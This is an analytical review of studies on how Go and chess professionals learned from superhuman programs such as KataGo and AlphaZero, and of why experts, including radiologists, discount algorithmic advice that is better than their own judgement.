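Before AI, the new move was 0.61 points worse on average than the others. Afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse. Leaving the known path had become almost free, perhaps because players now tested their new ideas with a program before trying them in a tournament. (The "other" moves are not all familiar ones. They include everything that comes after the first new move, when the sequence as a whole is already unprecedented.)

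The paper's title credits the improvement to novelty, which the regression doesn't establish. The first new move improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, but it is only one of the 60 moves, so it accounts for about 3% of the total gain. New openings could still have mattered more than this if they led to positions where the following moves were also better. In the text, Shin and colleagues write only that novelty may have improved decisions.

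### Did they understand the moves or memorise them?

Players could memorise a program's moves without understanding them. If they had done only that, their improvement should disappear in positions they had not memorised. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways.

- They dropped all the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves still improved after the arrival of superhuman AI.
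- They looked separately at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players should have no memorised answer ready. Quality still rose in moves 21 to 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's choices, because a memorised sequence would no longer apply. Those replies also improved.
- They repeated the novelty analysis using only new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Then they added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the archive, dated just before the arrival of superhuman AI, so that an idea copied from those games would no longer count as new. The jump in novelty remained in both cases.

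The blogger tuesdaybornwhale thinks these tests are misguided because they borrow their idea of memorisation from chess. In chess, the whole position matters for the next move, and players memorise whole positions. In Go, early play takes place in corners that hardly affect one another, and players memorise local patterns, called joseki. At move 7, one of the blogger's practice games stopped matching any game in a database of 80,000. By move 36, both players had still made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. In a typical tournament game, the blogger makes at most five to ten real decisions before move 60.

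If players regularly use only 20 corner patterns, they can combine them across the four corners in 20⁴ = 160,000 ways. A game can therefore be new as a whole even when every corner is standard, so the test on moves 21 to 50 provides much weaker evidence.

The other tests of move quality have a similar problem. As tuesdaybornwhale explains, an early position usually offers more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and experts know the alternatives as well as the program's first choice. The tests count a player who plays a memorised second-best move as having departed from the program. An opponent who departs from it has often just switched to another pattern that both players know.

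The tests on novelty are a bit stronger, but 600,000 moves amount to only 10,000 openings of 60 moves each. Professionals have probably seen many lines at home that are not in those openings.

The objection seems right about the tests. They show that players haven't just memorised whole-board sequences, but hardly any Go players try to do that. A better test would count a position as new only if the corner pattern had never appeared in professional games or in a large sample of the programs' own games. It would then check whether players' replies had still improved.

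Players may have learned more than patterns. Choosing the right corner pattern takes judgement, because it has to suit the stones elsewhere on the board. Those choices are presumably among the blogger's five to ten real decisions, and they may well have improved too, but averages over all early moves can't show whether they did.

The blogger's best evidence is the lack of improvement in the middle game, where players can no longer rely on memorised patterns. But the flaw in the measure could hide some progress there. If both players now open better, the game will tend to be closer at move 51, and in a close game each lost point reduces win probability more. Players could then lose fewer points per move and still show the same gap in win probability. Researchers could check this by scoring the games in points, which KataGo also estimates. The middle-game data also end in March 2020, after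 less than two and a half years of open-source programs, and players may have needed longer to improve at the harder part of the game.

Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so an improvement of 0.76 percentage points per move adds up to about 11 percentage points of win probability over the opening. The blogger estimates that losing one point of territory early in a game costs 10 to 20 percentage points. On that basis, the average player's opening improved by roughly half a point to one point of territory, or twice that by the end of 2019. Half a point can decide a professional game, but the gain is much smaller than the handicap of about 17 points that Shin Jin-seo received in 2026.

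The improved openings count as learning because players play them unaided in tournaments. The game records are much weaker evidence that players learned the program's strategy well enough to apply it in positions they hadn't studied.

Professionals now try to reproduce a program's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasons for them, according to Fanatical Futurist's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026). Shin Jin-seo opens KataGo every morning and works through its suggestions, a habit he has compared to an ascetic practice. He dates his rise to world number one to around 2020, when KataGo became much stronger. Live in the Future reports that his moves match the program's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. This doesn't prove that he imitates KataGo more than others do, since a stronger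 player will find the best move more often anyway.

Training with programs has also changed how players review their games. Professionals used to replay a game together and discuss where it went wrong. Shin Jin-seo said in an interview quoted by Choi and colleagues that this had become almost meaningless, because a program shows exactly how much each move weakened the player's position. He strongly praised the new method. But a commenter on the blog post *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* argues that engines are poor review partners because they are so strong, and that they can't replace what players gain from talking to one another. The blogger, who regularly studies with AI, describes a constant temptation to stop thinking when it is on, but also knows players who have clearly used it to improve.

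### Who gained most

Nobody has records of how much each professional studied with Go programs, so Choi and colleagues compared groups that probably used them to different degrees.

The clearest difference was by age. Players under 27 when Leela came out improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more per move than older ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that younger players trust algorithms more and are better at using new technology. The younger group's rate of agreement with the program's first choice also rose more than the older group's, by 3.1 percentage points, and the gap was 2.5 percentage points for its top three choices and 1.8 for its top five. This confirms that the players learned from the program, as Choi and colleagues conclude, but it is also what one would expect if they were memorising its top choices.

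Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones before the release and 58.5% afterwards. Adjusted for rank, opponent and other factors, their chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves accounted for only about a fifth of this increase. The rest could come from better play later in the game, which the opening scores don't measure. It could also have little to do with AI, because a 19-year-old professional in 2015 would probably have been stronger by 2019 anyway.

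The younger players' advantage in move quality was concentrated in the opening. It averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. If both figures come from the same games, the younger group gained only about 0.02 points more per move after move 30, roughly a tenth of the opening figure. This agrees with what the Korean records showed about the middle game, although it compares two groups that both had access to the programs. Choi and colleagues attribute the pattern to uncertainty early in the game, when there are so many possible moves that players used to rely on convention. On their account, a program's evaluations help most when players are least sure what to play.

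The improvement was also larger in China and South Korea than in Japan, where people took less interest in AlphaGo. On Google's index of searches for the program, China scored 100, South Korea 92 and Japan 4. An expert the researchers interviewed said the Japanese regard Go as an art form, which may have slowed adoption.

Players of every rank improved. The average gap fell by up to 49.3% among players near the bottom of the professional rankings and by up to 44.8% among the top tenth, so weaker professionals caught up slightly. The programs were free and ran on home computers, so a player outside the elite no longer needed strong colleagues to get good advice.

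Professionals who were older, Japanese or lower-ranked could also use the programs, so none of these comparisons includes a group without access to them. The comparisons therefore probably understate the total effect of AI.

### Fewer openings in use

As players learned from the same programs, their openings became more alike. A second study, *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), examined corner patterns in 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021. It defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the first quarter of the board where the players fought.

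For about 15 years before Leela's release, the four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total. Their share then rose to as much as 37%. The pattern that became the most popular had almost never appeared in professional play before, but it soon accounted for 18.7% of the total.

The researchers also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of concentration that economists normally apply to markets. It is the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns:

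$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

If $n$ patterns were equally common, the index would be $1/n$. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to professional play narrowing from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

This is consistent with the finding that play became more novel, because the two studies made different comparisons. Shin and colleagues compared whole-board sequences with everything in the archive since 1950, while Choi and colleagues compared corner patterns with others from the same year. If most professionals switch to the same few new patterns, their games will differ from past games and resemble one another. The increase in novelty is therefore poor evidence that individual players became more inventive.

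The convergence was strongest among the best players. In 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns started by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those started by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that a program doesn't explain why a pattern is good, so it takes a very strong player to see how to continue from it. This fits the earlier result that weaker professionals improved slightly more. They had more bad moves to eliminate, and could do that without following the newest patterns as closely as the best players did.

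Players also began to spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages of the game, where preparation doesn't help. Memorising an opening therefore has a real benefit, even for players who don't understand it. The lack of improvement in the middle game is a little more disappointing as a result, since players seem to have had more time to think there.

Some of the old variety was probably worth losing, because many of the old patterns turned out to favour one side. The new ones leave the two players more evenly balanced, as a standard pattern should. But if an early position usually offers ten or more moves of nearly equal value, players could play well without using so few patterns. Choi and colleagues think that professionals now put the program's evaluation ahead of their own style and preferences, at least in the opening.

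The convergence also makes players more likely to share one another's errors and the program's. When professionals worked out openings for themselves, different schools and rivals could expose each other's mistakes. An error in a program that everyone studies is more likely to go unnoticed, and people have exploited weaknesses even in a program as strong as KataGo.

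## Chess: turning a machine's strategy into human understanding

Game records couldn't show how well Go professionals understood the program's moves, partly because players had often prepared for the positions they reached. Chess offers two other kinds of evidence. Magnus Carlsen's chief analyst has described where Carlsen took ideas from AlphaZero, and researchers at Google DeepMind have tested four grandmasters on unfamiliar positions before and after they studied AlphaZero's play.

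### The march of the rook's pawn

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but it published ten of the program's games against Stockfish in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. Nielsen (2019), in *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, remembers players combing the papers for details. They could see which move AlphaZero usually chose against the Grünfeld Defence, a popular opening for Black, but the first paper didn't show the moves that would follow or explain the choice.

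In January 2019 two English players published *Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019), which tried to explain why AlphaZero played as it did. The book drew on more than 2,000 unpublished AlphaZero games, according to The Week in Chess' *Game Changer (AlphaZero)*. Sadler and Regan could also put their hypotheses to the DeepMind team and ask for experiments. One chapter is about the early advance of the rook's pawn.

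The columns of a chessboard are lettered a to h, and the h-pawn starts in front of the rook on the king's side. In the Grünfeld, Black usually shelters the king behind a bishop on g7. White pushes the h-pawn to h4, h5 and then h6, where it attacks the bishop. If the bishop retreats to h8, it takes up the corner, and the pawn stops the king from using g7. White may have no immediate threat, but Black has to defend a cramped king for a long time, sometimes even after the queens have been exchanged.

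Players already knew about the push. Doknjas (2022), in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, explains that engines built on neural networks rate it much more highly than older engines did. The older engines relied on hand-written rules and move-by-move calculation, and sometimes missed dangers that develop slowly. So players mostly learned how valuable the push was.

A player can copy the move by remembering that White plays h4 in a certain position. But to use the idea in other positions, he has to know what the pawn does on h6, and therefore when the push is worth giving up material for.

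Carlsen's games from 2019 contain examples of both. In a fast tie-break game in Stavanger, playing Black against Wesley So, he sacrificed a pawn on move 10, exactly as AlphaZero had done in a training game that *Game Changer* analyses. Nielsen admits that the moves after that were inaccurate. This was mainly copying, but it was enough for a draw, which won Carlsen the tie-break.

At the same tournament, Carlsen let Shakhriyar Mamedyarov take a pawn on the far side of the board while he pushed his own h-pawn to h6. Nielsen calls this a textbook example of AlphaZero's way of attacking. Mamedyarov, playing Black, was a pawn up and faced no immediate threat, but Nielsen considered his position strategically lost. Mamedyarov still managed to draw. Carlsen had already beaten Alexander Grischuk in a game with the same theme.

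Carlsen's game against Levon Aronian in Zagreb is better evidence of understanding. Sadler and Regan had noticed that AlphaZero tends to keep more free squares around its king than traditional engines do. In a position where White had always castled on the king's side, Carlsen castled on the queen's side, into what looked like open space. His king had four free squares there, while Aronian's had two. Nielsen cites no AlphaZero game with this position, so Carlsen seems to have applied the principle to a new position. But he could also have found the move with an engine at home, and the game score wouldn't show that.

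Two months before Stavanger, Mamedyarov had missed a chance to use the rook's pawn himself. Playing Black against Carlsen in Shamkir, he could have pushed his pawn from h4 to h3, but he chose traditional pressure along the h-file instead. Neither the live commentators nor the players afterwards mentioned the push. Nielsen suggests that humanity was not ready for it. But Stockfish rates the position as equal after the push and after several other moves, so overlooking it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

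Carlsen said that year that he had become "a very different player in terms of style", and credited AlphaZero and the grandmaster Daniil Dubov. His testimony and Nielsen's are strong evidence that AlphaZero influenced him, but weaker evidence of how much, since Nielsen works for Carlsen and picked the games afterwards.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

People who study a program's games tend to notice patterns like the ones they already know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* by searching AlphaZero's neural network without deciding beforehand what to look for.

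When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network turns the board into a list of numbers, called activations. In the layers the researchers used, the list has 16,384 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 16,384 dimensions. The researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the further a position's activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) had already shown that many human chess concepts can be read from the network in a similar way, although AlphaZero was never trained on human games.

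To find unknown concepts, Schut and colleagues used the program's search. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible sequences of play. The researchers took the sequence it preferred and compared it with a clearly worse one from the same position. They then looked for a direction $v$ that separated the two:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

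Here $z_t^{+}$ holds the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred sequence, and $z_t^{-}$ holds those after $t$ moves of the worse one. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in $v$ sets most of its entries to zero, so the concept depends on few parts of the network. The inequality needs a positive margin because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers added comparisons with sequences that went wrong a move or two later, which left fewer directions that fitted by accident.

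The researchers searched positions from AlphaZero's own games where two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. AlphaZero had probably learned the concepts found in these positions late in its training. Most of the resulting directions were still useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them.

To test whether a concept was **teachable**, they collected positions that fit it. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained this student network on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. If the concept was real, the student should improve on positions it hadn't seen, and by more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

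To test whether each concept was new, the researchers built one set of basic directions from grandmasters' games and another from AlphaZero's, then tried to reconstruct the concept from each set. They kept it only if AlphaZero's set gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The novelty filter is the weaker of the two because it compares games rather than what players know. Grandmasters may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it, or avoid it because it is too risky against a strong opponent. The researchers' other evidence for new concepts has the same limitation. In one late layer of AlphaZero's network, its games covered 8,269 independent dimensions and human games covered 7,857, but a dimension need not correspond to anything a player would call an idea.

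Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network of grandmaster strength. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers but only 50–65% from its deeper ones. This fits the decision to look for unfamiliar concepts in the later layers of AlphaZero's network, although failing to find human concepts in deep layers doesn't prove that those layers contain useful new ones.

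### Testing four grandmasters

A concept in this form is a list of numbers, which no chess player can study. The researchers therefore turned each concept into puzzles with AlphaZero's move as the solution, using positions where its preferred plan fitted the concept at every step.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put it on g5 first. Black drives it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop drops back to e3. The only difference is the black pawn on h6, which weakens Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out better. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice loses. A player who remembered only the bishop move would have learned very little.

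The players are anonymous in the published paper, but the 2023 preprint names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held world titles of some kind. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round, and no two players had the same set.

They first solved puzzles without help. They then saw the same puzzles with the move sequences AlphaZero had calculated, with no explanation in words and no labels for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles at random to the first and last tests.

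| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper prints a gain of 6 points for the last player, which would fit 7 out of 16.)

Together, the four players' score rose from 25% to 47%. With so few puzzles, luck could easily change one player's score by two or three, so only the first player's gain stands out individually. The evidence for learning is that all four improved.

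Schut and colleagues also looked at the 13 concepts separately. Players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Players solve whole puzzles, so each change is a whole number, and changes with this pattern that add up to 11 must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would then be at most about 2.7 times its standard error instead of seven times. It would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

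The larger problem is the lack of a control group. Nobody took both tests without studying AlphaZero's solutions in between, or after studying unrelated ones. The grandmasters might have improved because they had warmed up, or because the second set of puzzles was easier. They might also have learned that the natural move is usually wrong in this kind of test, which would help because the positions came from places where two very strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed.

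The researchers acknowledge this last possibility and reply that elite players already look for surprising moves routinely, so they should be harder to prime than weaker players. That is plausible, but a player who solves none of the first 12 puzzles has a strong reason to look harder. For the student network, Schut and colleagues compared a concept's own positions with random ones. They could have done something similar with the grandmasters by including puzzles from concepts each player hadn't studied. If scores on those puzzles had risen just as much, the players would have learned a general attitude rather than the particular concepts.

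The Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* also suggests that a grandmaster may miss a move because he can't calculate far enough rather than because he lacks a concept. In the bishop puzzle, he has to foresee the position after the queen sacrifice five moves ahead. Knowing the idea would tell him where to look, but he would still have to check that it works. The test recorded only whether he found AlphaZero's move.

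Even so, this is a stricter test of learning than the Go records allow, because the players had to find moves in positions they had not just studied. It suggests that very strong players can learn something general from worked examples without a verbal explanation. It is harder to say what they learned, because the researchers describe the concepts loosely, for example as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that a description may leave out what matters. One grandmaster called a plan useful but "not natural". A retest months later, or a search for the ideas in the players' tournament games, would have shown whether any of the learning lasted.

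Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero during study and see its replies. This would probably help, because Go professionals did not improve clearly until they had a program that could analyse any position they entered.

### Practising against early chess computers

Chess players could practise against machines long before the machines were superhuman. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used the early history of chess computers to test whether this practice made people better at beating other people. The first commercial chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977. A Western embargo on electronics and the lack of a Soviet product kept such machines out of the Soviet Union until about 1989, so for about 12 years only Western players could practise with them.

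The data cover the years 1970 to 2000, with over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, as Gaessler and Piezunka report. They estimated

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta \cdot \text{access}_{it} + \text{age}_{it} + \delta_t$$

where $y_{it}$ is the Elo rating of player $i$ in year $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ allows for differences between players, $\text{age}_{it}$ for the usual rise and decline with age, and $\delta_t$ for changes that affected everyone in a given year. Access is 1 for Western players from 1977 and for Soviet players from 1989, and 0 before that. The coefficient $\beta$ then measures how much more players improved when they had access than the other group did without it.

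The estimated average gain was about 11 Elo points, which raises a player's expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 0.5 to about 0.516 per game. This is small, but the average includes everyone who lived in a region with chess computers, even those who never used one. If half of the players used them and the rest gained nothing, the users gained about 22 points on average.

The timing supports the result. The two groups showed no systematic difference before 1977, Western players pulled ahead while only they had the machines, and the gap closed after 1989. Individual moves, which the researchers scored with Stockfish, also improved, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

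Comparing two regions can mislead if something else changed in one of them, and Soviet chess changed in many ways around 1989 besides the arrival of computers. The most useful check therefore compares players within the same region and year. In that comparison, the benefit was concentrated among players weaker than the best machine on sale. The effect became much smaller when the researchers added 250 or 500 rating points to the machines' strength in the analysis, as expected if players need a computer better than themselves. Professional Go players likewise showed no measurable benefit from a program weaker than they were.

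Players with few chess events nearby also gained more. The benefit was about a quarter smaller in countries where the density of events was one standard deviation higher. Players with access to a chess computer entered fewer tournaments, which suggests that the machine replaced some of their practice against people. During the 1980s, the spread in ratings grew less among Western players than among Soviet ones, so weaker players seem to have caught up a little.

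But players with access to chess computers gained less from their opponents' blunders, which Gaessler and Piezunka defined as the worst tenth of moves. They attribute this to the machine's consistency. Tired or distracted people make sudden mistakes, and players who practise against a computer get less experience of punishing them. This may be right, though the early machines also made plenty of mistakes, and nobody recorded the practice games. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest building training programs that occasionally blunder as people do.

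These computers were better than their owners but well below the best humans for most of the period. The study is therefore about the value of a stronger practice partner, and provides little evidence on whether people can learn a superhuman system's strategy.

### Preparing with engines

Elite players now do much of their opening preparation with superhuman engines, which the rules forbid during games. Leela Chess Zero, a free program built on the same approach as AlphaZero, appeared in 2018. Stockfish later added a neural network to its fast search. In a later book from New In Chess, Matthew Sadler describes running thousands of games between engines to help with his preparation and analysis.

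The new engines overturned many accepted judgements about openings. Doknjas describes a game between Grischuk and Hikaru Nakamura in which older engines rated Black's position as satisfactory and newer ones rated it much worse. Grischuk, playing White, agreed with the newer assessment. Doknjas also dates the sharp rise of the h-pawn attack against the Grünfeld to 2019, when top players were already widely using neural-network engines. *Game Changer* came out the same year, so the timing doesn't show how much players learned from the book and how much from their own engines.

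Nielsen gives an example from the Anti-Moscow Gambit, an opening he knew well, in which White gives up a pawn for long-term pressure. When he was helping Viswanathan Anand at the 2007 world championship, White pushed the h-pawn later or not at all. AlphaZero pushed it on move 9, and Carlsen did the same against Maxim Matlakov in 2019. Nielsen was struck by how calmly AlphaZero continued in the game that served as the model. A pawn down, it improved its position slowly, with no apparent hurry to justify the sacrifice, and this way of playing is much harder to prepare at home than a specific move.

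Players have since advanced the rook's pawn in quieter openings too. The Lichess post *Shankland's AlphaZero Attack in the London System* analyses a game from the 2025 Prague festival in which Sam Shankland had his h-pawn deep in Ediz Gurel's position by move 10. Regan told ChessBase India in an interview about *Game Changer* that club players could also use the idea.

Examples like these show that players use the plan, but not how common it has become or how much it has improved anyone's results. Counting how often the pawn reaches the sixth rank by move 15, before and after 2017, would show how common it has become. Understanding is harder to measure in elite chess, because a player may have worked out every move of an accurate opening with an engine the night before. A fair test would have to start with the player's first unprepared move, which usually only the player and their team can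 identify.

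## Why experts discount advice better than their own judgement

Go and chess professionals accept that programs play better than they do, and many study with one every day. Experts in other fields have often ignored better advice, even after seeing evidence of its quality. Psychologists noticed this in the 1950s, when the advice came from formulas simple enough to work out by hand.

### Formulas against clinicians

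In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe two ways to make a prediction from facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines them.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas on outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. The formulas did better than the experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of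 the others the two methods were close, and clear wins for the clinicians were much rarer.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) lists the usual explanations for why people ignored formulas. Critics said that a formula can't consider the individual or use qualitative information, and that it doesn't learn, whereas people improve with experience. Some found formulas dehumanising, or thought it unethical to leave important decisions to them. Others wanted perfect forecasts, which no formula could provide.

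The ethical objections don't depend on accuracy, so a better track record doesn't resolve them. The factual objections are easier to judge. If clinicians had gained much from qualitative information or experience, they should have outperformed the formulas more often.

Dietvorst and colleagues point out that most writing on why experts discount advice better than their own judgement was anecdotal. They mention one exception, a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result.

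### Seeing a machine make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people reject algorithms because they have seen them fail. In their first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done, as a percentile of their class, from application data such as test scores and essay quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

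The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the results, another saw the model's forecasts and the results, a third did both, and the last skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task, and 90–97% larger in a second task about airline traffic in US states. But people who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform them, although in one of the two airline studies the difference for that group could have been due to chance.

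Confidence ratings suggest that people discount a model's advice because seeing its mistakes lowers their confidence in it. On a five-point scale, people who had skipped the practice rated their confidence in the model at 3.04, against 2.49 for those who had seen its forecasts. Seeing their own forecasts hardly changed people's confidence in themselves, although they made larger mistakes than the model. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who leaves the usual route, arrives late and shrugs it off, but may stop trusting a GPS device that makes the same mistake.

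People reasonably thought less of the model after seeing it perform, because they had read that it was sophisticated and its predictions were then off by an average of 23 percentiles. Their mistake was to switch to their own predictions, which were worse. Even among people who were equally confident in the model's predictions and their own, most relied on their own.

The student task also made it hard to learn that the model was better. Over 15 forecasts, its lead was small enough that about a third of the people who saw both sets of forecasts had done better than the model. This doesn't explain the results of the airline task, where at least nine in ten people saw the model win, usually by a wide margin.

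The choice in these experiments was all or nothing. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Small departures from the best weight add little error, so letting experts make limited adjustments could get them to use a better forecast with little loss of accuracy.

### Lay people and national security professionals

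The participants in those studies were students and online workers, so the results don't show how experts behave. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested both experts and lay people in *Algorithm appreciation*, and their results for lay people seem at first to contradict the earlier ones.

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' guesses, while others read that it was the average of those guesses. Both descriptions were true. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people.

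The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. When people had to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

People can also give an algorithm more weight than a human adviser and still give it far too little. Logg and colleagues told another group that the advice they received came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. The best weights were about 0.5 for the single person and nearly 1 for the algorithm. On average, people gave the single person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they fell much further short of the best weight for the algorithm.

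For the comparison with experts, the researchers recruited 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors, and 301 online workers. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and forecast whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm. The online workers gave more weight to the algorithm, and with its help they forecast more accurately than the professionals.

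The evidence on accuracy comes from only three events, so it can't show whether ignoring this source of advice is a bad policy in the long run. The advice gave the events probabilities of 20%, 12% and 54%. The first, Tesla meeting the target, didn't happen, but the other two did. On the version of the Brier score that Logg and colleagues used, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), the advice scored 0.08, 1.55 and 0.42, an average of 0.68. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.50.

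The finding that professionals gave advice less weight doesn't depend on how the events turned out. Some professionals may have known things about sanctions policy that the advice left out, which would justify giving it less weight, but the experiment didn't measure this. Logg and colleagues cite a similar result from law, where experienced attorneys gave advice less weight than law students did when estimating verdicts.

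### Radiologists who moved toward the AI without improving

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared 227 professional radiologists' use of an AI's advice with the best use they could have made of it.

The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and gave a probability for each of several medical conditions. The AI, CheXpert, was an image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays. Radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI never used the history.

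One group of radiologists read every case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the case. Another group read each case first without the AI and then with it. The researchers could therefore compare the same radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without the AI.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five chest specialists to estimate the probability of each condition and counted it as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel.

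The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that the AI or a radiologist gives a higher probability of the condition to a random patient who has it than to one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of the AI and a radiologist would have scored 0.88.

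When radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, the average distance between their answers and the AI's fell by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

Open distrust doesn't explain well why experts discount better advice. In a survey afterwards, only 16% of respondents thought the AI was inaccurate, and only 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

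On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when it gave a middling one. The AI also helped radiologists who had been uncertain, but worsened the judgement of those who had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

Underweighting the AI's advice can't explain the losses in accuracy. A radiologist who makes only this error adjusts her judgement in the right direction but by too little, so her answers should still improve or stay the same. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also looked for correlation neglect, which here means treating the AI's reading as independent of the radiologist's own even though both come from the same X-ray.

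They described each radiologist's answer with the AI in terms of log odds, where $p$ is a probability and its log odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\text{log odds with AI} = b \times \text{update from AI} + d \times \text{log odds without AI}$$

A radiologist who combines the information correctly has $b = d = 1$ and uses the correct update. If $b$ is below $d$, she underweights the AI relative to her own reading. To test for correlation neglect, the researchers calculated the update in two ways. The correct version measures what the AI's probability adds to what the radiologist already reported. The naive version compares the AI's probability only with how common the condition is, as if the radiologist hadn't seen the X-ray.

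The naive version fitted the radiologists' answers much better, with $b$ at 0.26 and $d$ at 0.88. So the radiologists made both errors. They gave the AI's prediction about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve, and they ignored the prediction's overlap with their own reading.

Suppose a condition affects 20% of patients. A radiologist puts the probability at 30%, and a well-calibrated AI puts it at 40%. With the estimated values of $b$ and $d$, she would move to about 38%. If the AI found independent evidence, the correct answer is 53%, so 38% is too low. If the AI only picked up a shadow she had already taken into account, she should have stayed at 30%, so 38% is too high. A radiologist who can't tell these situations apart will make both kinds of mistake.

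In 22.5% of assessments, the naive update was in the wrong direction, and the AI increased radiologists' average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, the naive update was in the right direction and no larger than the correct update, and the AI reduced the error by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, the naive update was too large, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these effects add up to almost zero, which matches the lack of improvement overall.

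Fear of being sued for missing something can't be the main reason radiologists discount the AI's advice. If it were, they would accept the advice only when it raised the probability of disease. But on average they revised their answers downward when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

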